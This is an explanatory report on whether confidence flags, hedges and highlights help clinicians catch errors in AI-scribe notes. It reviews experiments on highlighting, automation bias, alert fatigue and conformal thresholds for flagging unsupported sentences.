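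In one experiment, 24 bilingual people judged whether pairs of sentences differed in meaning. Judgments were more accurate with highlights for both English–French and English–Spanish pairs, although the researchers used a lenient threshold for significance (*p* = 0.1). Agreement between participants also rose, from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

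In a second experiment, 40 speakers of Portuguese and English looked for serious errors in 50 translations. Ten had a small change that reversed the meaning, such as "harms" for "benefits". Another ten had errors of other kinds, such as an invented phrase. With highlights, people found significantly more of the reversed meanings, which readers without highlights often missed completely. Highlights did not reliably help with the other errors, which people usually noticed anyway, though some rated them as minor.

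This is encouraging for catching errors that read smoothly in a clinical note, such as a dropped "not" or a halved dose. But each participant judged one short pair of texts at a time and knew which passage to compare, while a clinician reviewing a whole note also has to decide where to look.

Briakou and colleagues did not report separate results for errors that the software failed to highlight, so we don't know whether highlighting made readers miss more of them. Some participants worried that they might overlook such errors if they relied on the highlights. Some also complained of false alarms, and the experiment did not compare the software's highlights with perfect ones.

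### Code: what the highlight marks matters

The experiments on dictation and translation do not show whether token probability, the easiest signal to obtain, helps readers. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a better signal. Thirty programmers each did three short tasks, with ten minutes per task to fix errors in AI-written code. They did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens a programmer would probably need to edit.

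To make the last kind, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, six per task, and then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. These highlights were close to an answer key, and no software could produce them this way for new code. Both kinds marked about 200 characters in total, so neither had the advantage of covering more text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
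|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones. They were also faster with edit-based highlights than with none, but this difference was less certain (*p* = 0.066). On all three tasks, they passed the most tests with edit-based highlights, though the differences were not significant. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because many programmers ran out of time.

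Low-probability highlights often fell where the model had several acceptable choices, such as the name of a variable or the start of a new step. In one task, the code wrongly added a zero to every answer. The edit-based display highlighted only that zero, while the low-probability display highlighted ordinary, correct code.

Programmers changed or removed 65% of the tokens with edit-based highlights, compared with 47% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference (26% compared with 23%). One programmer saw so many of these highlights that he or she ignored them as noise.

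There was no clear sign that programmers neglected the unmarked code. With edit-based highlights, they changed 13% of the unmarked tokens, and judging from the published averages, they changed about the same share of those tokens when nothing was highlighted. But most of these tokens were correct, so the rate is a poor measure of missed errors.

The task with the extra zero provides a more direct check. Deleting the zero made the code pass the tests but left it wrong in one rare case, which had no highlight. Three of nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete fix, compared with two of eleven without highlights. Those three also submitted sooner on average, after 6.8 minutes instead of 7.5. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance, but the numbers are far too small to establish it.

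### What carries over to a clinician signing a note?

The older experiments used recognisers and language models that are now out of date, so their accuracy at marking errors does not predict that of a current scribe. The way people divide their attention between marked and unmarked text is less likely to have changed.

The best reason to expect similar behaviour from clinicians is that highlights helped people deal with marked errors in several settings. People who dictated text found more of the underlined mistakes, programmers edited more of the tokens that needed it, and professional translators corrected more planted errors. The dictation task also resembles signing a note in an important way, because participants had to compare the text with their memory of what they had said, as a doctor does after a visit.

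Clinicians may also have more to gain from flags than the people dictating, who found about four in five errors without help. Physicians in the simulated message experiment missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. If clinicians find so few errors unaided, there are more errors that flags could help them catch and fewer that flags could make them miss.

However, errors were much more common in most of these experiments than they are in clinical notes:

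| Material | How common errors were |
|---|---|
| Dictated paragraphs (Vertanen and Kristensson) | 8.5% of words, or nearly two per paragraph |
| Portuguese–English translations (Briakou and colleagues) | 40% had a serious error |
| AI-written code (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Every task |
| Notes from three scribes (Fox and colleagues) | 31.3% of notes had a verified error |

People who find an error in almost every text have more reason to keep looking than a clinician whose last ten notes seemed correct. The clinician would also see more false flags for each correct one. Clinicians could start ignoring the flags, as at least one programmer did with the low-probability highlights. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people respond after weeks of false alarms.

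Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that highlighting loses its value when a recogniser makes many mistakes, because so much of the text is marked that users check everything anyway. Highlighting could therefore be more useful when errors are rarer, but in clinical notes this reasoning holds only if the detector also raises few false alarms.

Time is another difference. Participants in the dictation task had nothing else to do and spent almost ten seconds on a paragraph of 20 words. At that pace, a 400-word note would take more than three minutes, not counting time spent typing corrections. According to *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Clinicians with less time than that have to skip part of the review, and flags could lead them to read only the marked passages.

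Having been in the room helps a doctor catch some errors more than others. The doctor will probably remember whether the patient was examined, but may not remember the exact dose or the day the pain began. The people dictating, by contrast, had spoken the words only seconds earlier.

A correct, specific flag should therefore help a clinician find the error it marks. It is plausible but unproven that clinicians will also find fewer of the unmarked errors, since the dictation results and the Dutch translations point towards this while the Italian translations and the code do not. The size of either effect in a clinic is unknown. Near-perfect highlights brought only modest or uncertain gains in translation and code, so a hospital shouldn't assume that gains in detector accuracy will produce equal gains in the quality of its notes.

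A suitable experiment would have clinicians see actors playing patients and sign the AI-drafted notes several hours later. Most notes would be correct, and a few would contain planted errors. One group of clinicians would get no flags, another would get flags from real software, and a third would get flags on every planted error and nowhere else. Comparing the last two groups would show how much a better detector could help. The researchers would count corrections to flagged and unflagged errors separately, along with any correct sentences that clinicians changed because of a false flag.

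## Do the signals lead clinicians to trust the right passages?

A clinician may like an AI scribe, call it trustworthy and still sign notes that contain errors. Patients benefit only from appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. A good confidence signal should therefore lower clinicians' trust in incorrect passages and maintain or raise it in correct ones.

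### How researchers measure liking, trust and reliance

Questionnaires measure liking and trust. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked hospital staff to rate statements about generative AI. Their usefulness scale included "GenAI helps me produce documentation faster", and their trust scale included "The clinical text produced by GenAI tools is factually accurate". Someone who finds the software fast but inaccurate would agree with only the first statement.

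To measure reliance, researchers have to watch what people do with output they know to be right or wrong. In a common design, a doctor answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Two rates summarise the result:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the doctor adopted the advice.
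- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the doctor kept the right answer.

A perfect reader would score 100% on both RAIR, the share of wrong initial answers corrected after right advice, and RSR, the share of right initial answers kept despite wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%, so physicians who started with a right answer and received wrong advice gave up their answer about a third of the time. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found the opposite problem among dermatologists, who resisted wrong advice in 85.6% of cases but adopted right advice in only 10%.

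A clinician reviewing a note doesn't give a first answer, so these rates become the share of wrong passages the clinician corrects and the share of right passages the clinician leaves unchanged. In the invented cough note, appropriate reliance means correcting the paracetamol dose and keeping the plan for an X-ray.

Trust and preference ratings can't replace these rates. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians gave a diagnostic tool an average of 5.18 out of 7 for trust. They were more confident in their decisions when they used it, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred the AI's visible reasoning in 265 cases, but they ranked its final output as the one they would most rely on in only 153 of them.

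Clinicians can judge a case correctly and still act on a wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had put in the right diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An experiment on notes should therefore check whether the signed notes are accurate, as well as asking clinicians which sentences they believe.

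### Why a signal that raises trust everywhere can do harm

A supporting citation can make clinicians more likely to trust AI advice even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians adopted right advice more often when it came with a citation (77%, compared with 34% without one), but they resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, compared with 92%).

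The gain is 43 percentage points and the loss is 57, so if the citations caused both changes, they would improve a doctor's answers overall only where useful corrections were at least 1.3 times as common as harmful ones. The citations may not have caused the changes, because questions with a supporting citation may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Trusting the AI more has a less favourable balance of benefit and risk in note review than in diagnosis. A doctor making a diagnosis can gain from extra trust, because the AI may supply an answer the doctor missed. A correct sentence in a note needs no action, so extra trust in it can only save time or prevent an unnecessary edit. Suppose that 985 of 1,000 sentences are correct and a clinician fixes 8 of the 15 errors. If an "AI-verified" badge makes the clinician read less carefully and fix only 5, the record contains 10 errors instead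 of 7.

Source links could have a similar effect if clinicians treat a link as proof without opening it. A product that links every sentence would then make the whole note look checked. Nobody has shown this effect for AI scribes.

### What hospital staff report about checking

Stoiacovici and colleagues also asked how much people check, in a survey of 126 physicians, nurses and other professionals at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for referral letters and discharge documents.

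These regular users reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.0%). Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had encountered at least one clinically relevant error, which the questionnaire defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record uncorrected.

Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it (correlation −0.31, confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06). Users were generally wary, with an average trust score of 44.4 out of 100, and 73% were concerned about factual errors.

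A survey taken at one moment can't show that trust makes people check less. Checking less may instead make people trust the output more, because they see fewer of its errors. Or some people may use the software for simpler documents, where they have good reason both to trust it and to check less.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in another of the survey's results. Users who had encountered an error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. Encountering an error may have made them more careful, but users who check more outputs are also more likely to find errors.

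The percentages are self-reported, and nobody compared them with the users' actual behaviour. Checking 70% of outputs also does not necessarily mean neglecting the rest. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may concentrate on documents and passages they consider risky. That would be sensible if they know where the errors are, but the survey did not test whether they do.

### A trial of faulty diagnostic advice

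An experiment can isolate the effect of faulty output by randomly choosing who sees it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's advice unchanged. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

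| | Sound advice | Faulty advice in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The difference in reasoning scores is an average over all six cases. If the faulty advice did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, it lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. This harm occurred even though using ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

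The trial shows that faulty advice caused worse diagnoses than sound advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the physicians given faulty advice did than they would have done alone.

The trial also tested diagnosis rather than note review. A physician solving a written case has to judge which explanation is most likely, while a clinician checking a note can compare it with the transcript or remember the visit, so errors in notes should be easier to confirm. But the physicians in the trial had more than twelve minutes per case, much longer than most clinicians could spend on a note. The 14-point loss is therefore good evidence that trained doctors can follow a wrong AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors they would leave in a note.

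### Does expressed doubt lower trust only in wrong answers?

The most informative experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), separated right from wrong answers. In it, 404 people recruited online answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw an AI's answers, which were right for half the questions.

For one group, the AI never hedged. For two others, it hedged half its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random. These are the shares of final answers that people got right:

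| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answer | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges reduced reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones, but the gain on wrong answers was larger than the loss on right ones. In the first-person group, people did about 8 percentage points better when the AI hedged on a wrong answer and 4 points worse when it hedged on a right one. With impersonal hedges, they did 15 points better on wrong answers and 12 points worse on right ones.

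The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A flag that marked likely errors might do better, but people with no AI answers still did best on the questions the AI got wrong.

The experiment also shows why user satisfaction is a poor guide to which version helps people most. People in the first-person group got more answers right overall than those whose AI never hedged (72.8% compared with 63.9%), but they were less willing to use the system (2.91 compared with 3.25 out of 5). The two groups rated their systems almost equally trustworthy.

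#### What readers infer from wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's own confidence with readers' confidence in it. Across their experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing, so the explanations evidently conveyed little of the uncertainty in the probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong answers. Any flag that comes with a long justification could have the same effect.

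In a further experiment, the explanations began with wording such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence. For these, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so matched wording lowered their confidence more where the model was more likely to be wrong.

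Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most participants didn't know enough to find a better answer. Steyvers and colleagues show that a signal can improve people's beliefs without improving the result. A doctor who remembers the visit or can open the transcript is better placed to act on a warning, but a colleague finishing the note might not be.

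The wording of a confidence signal can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although most people would consider these two phrases nearly equivalent. All the percentages are multiples of four, so each may rest on only about 25 responses. The rates also don't show whether people relied on the right answers. A hospital that wants flags for the same level of doubt to prompt the same amount of checking should still use one fixed wording for each level.

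#### Scores and traffic lights shown to clinicians

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied healthcare professionals using AI for breast cancer diagnosis. Low confidence scores made them trust the AI less, agree with it less, and take longer. High scores slightly raised trust. The overall agreement rate combines correct and incorrect suggestions, so it can't show whether participants became cautious about mainly the incorrect ones.

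*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) looked specifically at wrong output. Five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. When the classification was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The score didn't prevent overreliance, but the experts always saw one, so they might have agreed with more wrong classifications without it.

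The strongest evidence in favour of signals comes from a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Like the trial of faulty advice, it gave AI-trained physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, with deliberate errors in the advice for three cases. All 72 physicians had access to the faulty advice, but only one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for the advice on each case, coloured red, amber or green. Each case's rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

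Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This benefit came from a signal that software can produce without an answer key. But Qazi and colleagues' figure is an average over sound and faulty advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues reduced reliance only on the faulty advice or made physicians more cautious about all of it, which could have helped on balance because half the advice was wrong. In notes, where few sentences are wrong, general caution would take more time for each error it prevented.

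### When an unmarked passage looks verified

An unflagged passage may give clinicians false reassurance if they assume the software has checked it and found it correct. Underlining may have had this effect in the dictation experiment, where people seemed to find fewer of the unmarked errors.

In the hedging experiment, people who saw hedges on some answers did not accept more of the unhedged wrong answers than people whose AI never hedged. This suggests that the hedges did not make the other answers look verified. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the two groups with hedges got 43.6% and 32.8% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group without hedges.

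This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out false reassurance in a clinic. The hedges were random and there were only eight questions, so people had no chance to learn that unhedged answers were usually safe. Clinicians who used flags that worked well would learn that unflagged passages are usually safe.

A study of mammograms suggests that an AI system's good record can strongly influence radiologists. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The radiologists saw explicit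 suggestions, which may have a stronger effect than the absence of a flag.

One likely mechanism is that people stop looking for other evidence. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information. For a clinician, that other information is the transcript, the recording and their own memory of the visit.

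### Can hospitals prevent false reassurance?

#### Training

Teaching clinicians about the limits of AI doesn't seem to be enough on its own. All the physicians in the trial of faulty advice had received 20 hours of training, and the errors still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* followed six readers as they used software that marks possible nodules on chest X-rays. Practice did not clearly improve their judgment of the marks. They wrongly dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, 16 in the first two sets of images and 16 in the last two. The number of false marks they accepted fell from ten to six, but this difference was not significant.

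Most of the correct marks they dismissed were on nodules that were hard to see. If clinicians behave the same way with notes, they may reject flags on the subtle errors they most need help with. Training could include subtle errors, like a dose that is half what the doctor advised, and have clinicians open the source before they dismiss the flag.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose teaching physicians to treat uncertainty scores as signals of reliability, not proof of truth. The advice is sound for both flagged and unflagged text, but the paper is a viewpoint and doesn't test it.

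#### Stating what the flag does not cover

A product could tell the clinician what its check can't detect. For the cough note, it might display, "This check compares the draft with the transcript. It does not detect missing facts or misheard words." The clinician would then know that a draft with no flags could still leave out an allergy.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues provides indirect support, because one of its two cues told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was in general. Physicians saw both cues together, so the benefit may have come entirely from the other cue, a traffic light. A statement of benchmark accuracy is also less specific than a list of what a check misses.

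The position of the message may affect whether it works. A sentence repeated at the bottom of every note is easy to ignore after the first week. Clinicians could act more easily on "Allergies not checked for omissions" if it appeared beside the allergy list. A hospital could compare the two positions by showing each to a random half of its clinicians and counting how many missing allergies each group restores.

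#### Planting known errors

A hospital could also insert errors into the unflagged text of some drafts and tell clinicians afterwards which ones they missed, to keep them checking that text. The two trials with ChatGPT planted errors only to measure how physicians responded, so they don't show whether this would make clinicians more vigilant.

In the Romanian survey, users who had met an error reported checking more. Meeting an error may have made them more careful, or careful users may simply find more errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, notes that trust sometimes collapsed after people saw the AI make a mistake, even when its performance was within expected bounds. Clinicians who lost trust in a useful scribe might go back to writing every note themselves.

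The hospital could also use planted errors to estimate the rates *a* and *u* in the earlier formula, because it would know where each error was. It would plant some in flagged passages and others in unflagged ones, then measure the share of each that clinicians correct. The estimates would be rough at first. If clinicians corrected 30 of 50 planted errors in unflagged text, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%.

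A planted error could stay in the record. Practice notes about invented patients would avoid this risk, but clinicians would know they were being tested and might read more carefully than usual. In real drafts, the software would have to restore the correct text and show the clinician the change before the signature takes effect. Until then, it would also have to keep the error out of anything other staff or software might read, such as a medication list or a patient's visit summary.

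## How should passages be chosen for review when time is short?

When a clinician can't check every sentence, it is sometimes better to check one where an error could injure the patient, such as a drug dose, than a more doubtful one where an error is usually harmless, such as a job title.

### Weighing doubt against harm

Let *p* be the chance that a passage is wrong, *H* the harm if the error stays in the record, and *C* the cost of checking. If the clinician skips the check, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the clinician makes the check and it always reveals the error, the loss is only *C*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

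*p* × *H* > *C*.

Harm and cost need a common unit, and one ten-second check will do. If a hospital would accept 200 extra checks to keep one wrong dose out of the record, the harm of a wrong dose is 200. Here are some invented numbers:

| Passage | Chance of error | Harm | Expected harm | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 5% | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Patient's job | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

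The patient's job is six times as likely to be wrong as the dose, but only the dose is worth checking. The dose would be worth checking at any chance of error above 1 in 200. Other social details can matter much more than a job title. For example, whether a frail patient can safely go home may depend on whether they live alone.

If a check reveals only a share *d* of errors, the condition for it to be worthwhile becomes *p* × *d* × *H* > *C*. In the Fox census, for example, rereading the transcript could not have settled the aspirin allergy, because the mention of it was inaudible. Asking the patient could have, though it takes longer. When there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the clinician should start with those that prevent the most expected harm per second.

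This comparison needs a calibrated probability, because a score that ranks doses well against each other can still mislead when software compares a dose with a job title. If the true chance of a wrong dose were 0.3% instead of 5%, the expected harm would be 0.6 and the check would no longer be worthwhile.

Few hospitals will have exact figures for harm, but rough weights may be enough. A hospital could assign weights of 1, 10 and 100 to minimal, moderate and major harm on Abridge's scale. A passage with a 2% chance of a major error would then rank above one with a 15% chance of a moderate error.

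### When errors are rare, most flags are false

Suppose that 1.47% of 1,000 note sentences are wrong, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found for unsupported sentences. A detector flags 80% of the wrong sentences, along with some correct ones:

| Correct sentences flagged | Real errors flagged | False flags | Flags that are right | Flags per 29-sentence note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 99 | 11% | 3.2 |
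| 2% | 12 | 20 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 12 | 10 | 54% | 0.6 |

At a 10% false-flag rate, about 12 of about 110 flags mark real errors. Reducing the rate to 2% finds no more errors, but it leaves the clinician fewer than a third as many flags to read. Real detectors may struggle to match this, since only about three in ten flagged tokens were unsupported when Xiao and colleagues tested their method on model-written summaries.

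Even the flags in the top row could save time. At ten seconds each, checking 110 flagged sentences takes 18 minutes, while checking all 1,000 takes nearly three hours. A flagged sentence has an 11% chance of being wrong, so it is worth checking if the error would do more harm than losing the time that about nine checks take. For an unflagged sentence, which has a 0.33% chance of being wrong, the threshold is about 300 checks. This calculation holds only if the clinician gives the hundredth flag as much attention as the first.

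### What happened with medication alerts

Prescribing software already warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and they override most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites research in which clinicians overrode 87.3% of even the most severe interaction alerts.

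Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. When most alerts don't require a change, clinicians can easily dismiss the few that do.

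Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance of those had little room to fall further.

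The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. So the volume and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than a busy schedule or the loss of novelty. But these are associations, and clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways.

If flags on notes followed the same pattern, reducing them from 3.2 to 0.9 per note would make clinicians more than twice as likely to act on each one. The comparison is loose because a medication alert interrupts doctors to warn that a decision they have just made may be wrong, while a flag on a note marks the software's wording as doubtful, and the doctor may know at once whether it is correct.

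### From flagged errors to corrected errors

The formula from the start of the report adds the errors clinicians correct in flagged text to those they correct in unflagged text. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians rely on the flags and so detect 80% of errors in flagged text but only 10% in unflagged text. The baseline of 33% comes from the simulated message experiment.

| Share of errors flagged | Corrected in flagged text | Corrected in unflagged text | Total corrected |
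|---|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | – | – | 33% |
| 80% | 64% | 2% | 66% |
| 30% | 24% | 7% | 31% |

When the software flags 80% of the errors, clinicians make twice as many corrections as they would unaided, but when it flags only 30%, they make slightly fewer, even though they respond well to each correct flag. The software has to flag about a third of the errors to match unaided review.

Flagging more text can reduce the number of errors clinicians catch. Suppose a looser threshold raises coverage, the share of errors that fall in flagged text, from 60% to 90%, but the extra false alarms reduce detection in flagged text from 80% to 40%. If clinicians catch 10% of errors in unflagged text in both cases, the share of all errors caught would fall from 52% to 37%. A hospital that chose the threshold by coverage alone would pick the looser one and miss more errors.

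In a small clinician study by Bedi and colleagues, three reviewers removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences that were flagged and 58% of those that were not. In reviews without any flags, they removed or rewrote 47%. The flags apparently neither directed attention to the marked sentences nor made reviewers neglect the rest. But one reviewer rewrote most summaries from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians who use flags every day.

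### Thresholds with a guarantee

Flagging doubtful sentences requires choosing a cutoff score. The usual default is 0.5, but its effect varies with the checker and the type of document. Bedi and colleagues tested this default in seven combinations of checker and document type. In five of the seven, more than 15% of documents contained at least one unsupported sentence that the checker did not flag.

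Conformal methods instead use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps missed errors below a chosen limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applied the idea to language models, removing claims that fell below the threshold. Bedi and colleagues keep the claims and flag them. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect *n* drafts and label each sentence as supported or unsupported.
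2. Have a checking model score how well the source supports each sentence, from 0 to 1.
3. For each possible threshold, count the drafts in which at least one unsupported sentence scores above it and so escapes a flag. Call this number *k*.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the limit, α.
5. In new drafts, flag every sentence that scores at or below the threshold.

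With 99 labelled drafts and a limit of 15%, the threshold can miss an error in at most 14 of them, because (14 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.15. Adding 1 to both counts treats the next, unseen draft as a miss, which makes the threshold more cautious when there are few examples.

The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 15% of new drafts will contain an unsupported sentence that the software didn't flag. This is weaker than a guarantee that the software will flag 85% of unsupported sentences. If 35% of drafts contained an unsupported sentence, the software could miss one in up to 43% of those drafts and still meet the limit. If only 15% of drafts contained one, the software could meet the limit without flagging anything.

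#### How many flags the guarantee requires

Bedi and colleagues met the 15% limit across five kinds of document by flagging 8% to 24% of sentences. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents still had a miss.

The guarantee holds even with a poor checking model, but the clinician then has more to read. With a small open model as the checker, the procedure had to flag every sentence in two kinds of document to meet the limit. The share of sentences flagged also depends on which model writes the draft. For notes drafted from conversations, the procedure flagged 14% of sentences when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them and 62% when GPT-5 did. Bedi and colleagues suggest that drafts from the newer models contain more sentences that the checker rates as only partly supported.

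Another way to meet the limit is to withhold whole drafts that are doubtful, but this required rejecting between 28% and 84% of summaries, including many with no unsupported sentences. Flagging individual sentences lets the clinician keep the rest of the draft.

#### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that new notes resemble the calibration notes, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge summaries from one private collection and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of the long summaries had a miss. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar failure on general tasks when the calibration claims came from a different source. A scribe update, a new note template or a new specialty could also break the assumption, so the hospital would need to recalibrate after each.

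Because the guarantee is an average, one department can have many more misses than another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that models were underconfident on drug labels but overconfident on radiology reports. Separate thresholds for each category of information revealed differences that a single threshold hid. A hospital could set a stricter limit for doses than for social history if it had enough labelled errors of each kind.

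When the calibration set is small, reliability depends partly on luck. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) showed this with images of bowel tissue. Their software listed possible tissue types for each image, and the list was supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. With only ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that contained the right type less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this no longer happened. The average over many calibrations was above 90% throughout, but a hospital would probably calibrate only once.

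For omissions, Bedi and colleagues use a stricter procedure that gives 95% confidence that the threshold meets the limit. A 15% limit requires at least 19 labelled documents. With fewer, the software shows the clinician the entire source.

The guarantee also covers only what is labeled as an error. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label the calibration documents. In a sample of 15 notes drafted from conversations, the flags missed an error in 7% of notes according to GPT-5's labels, but in 20% and 27% according to two clinicians. The sample is tiny, but both clinicians' figures exceed the 15% limit. A hospital could use clinicians' labels for calibration instead, but the labeling would take up their time.

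Automatic labels can fail more badly on imaging reports. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists judge 970 AI-written reports against the X-rays. An automatic score that earlier conformal work had used to define an acceptable report showed no positive association with the radiologists' judgements. That score counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each, so a threshold based on it could meet its limit while missing the most harmful errors. Bedi and colleagues' limit also treats serious and minor errors alike, and they name weighting by severity as future work.

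#### Clinical use

These studies used stored documents and images. Bedi and colleagues' test with three clinicians came closest to clinical use, but the clinicians reviewed benchmark documents outside live care, with flags from an earlier version of the software.

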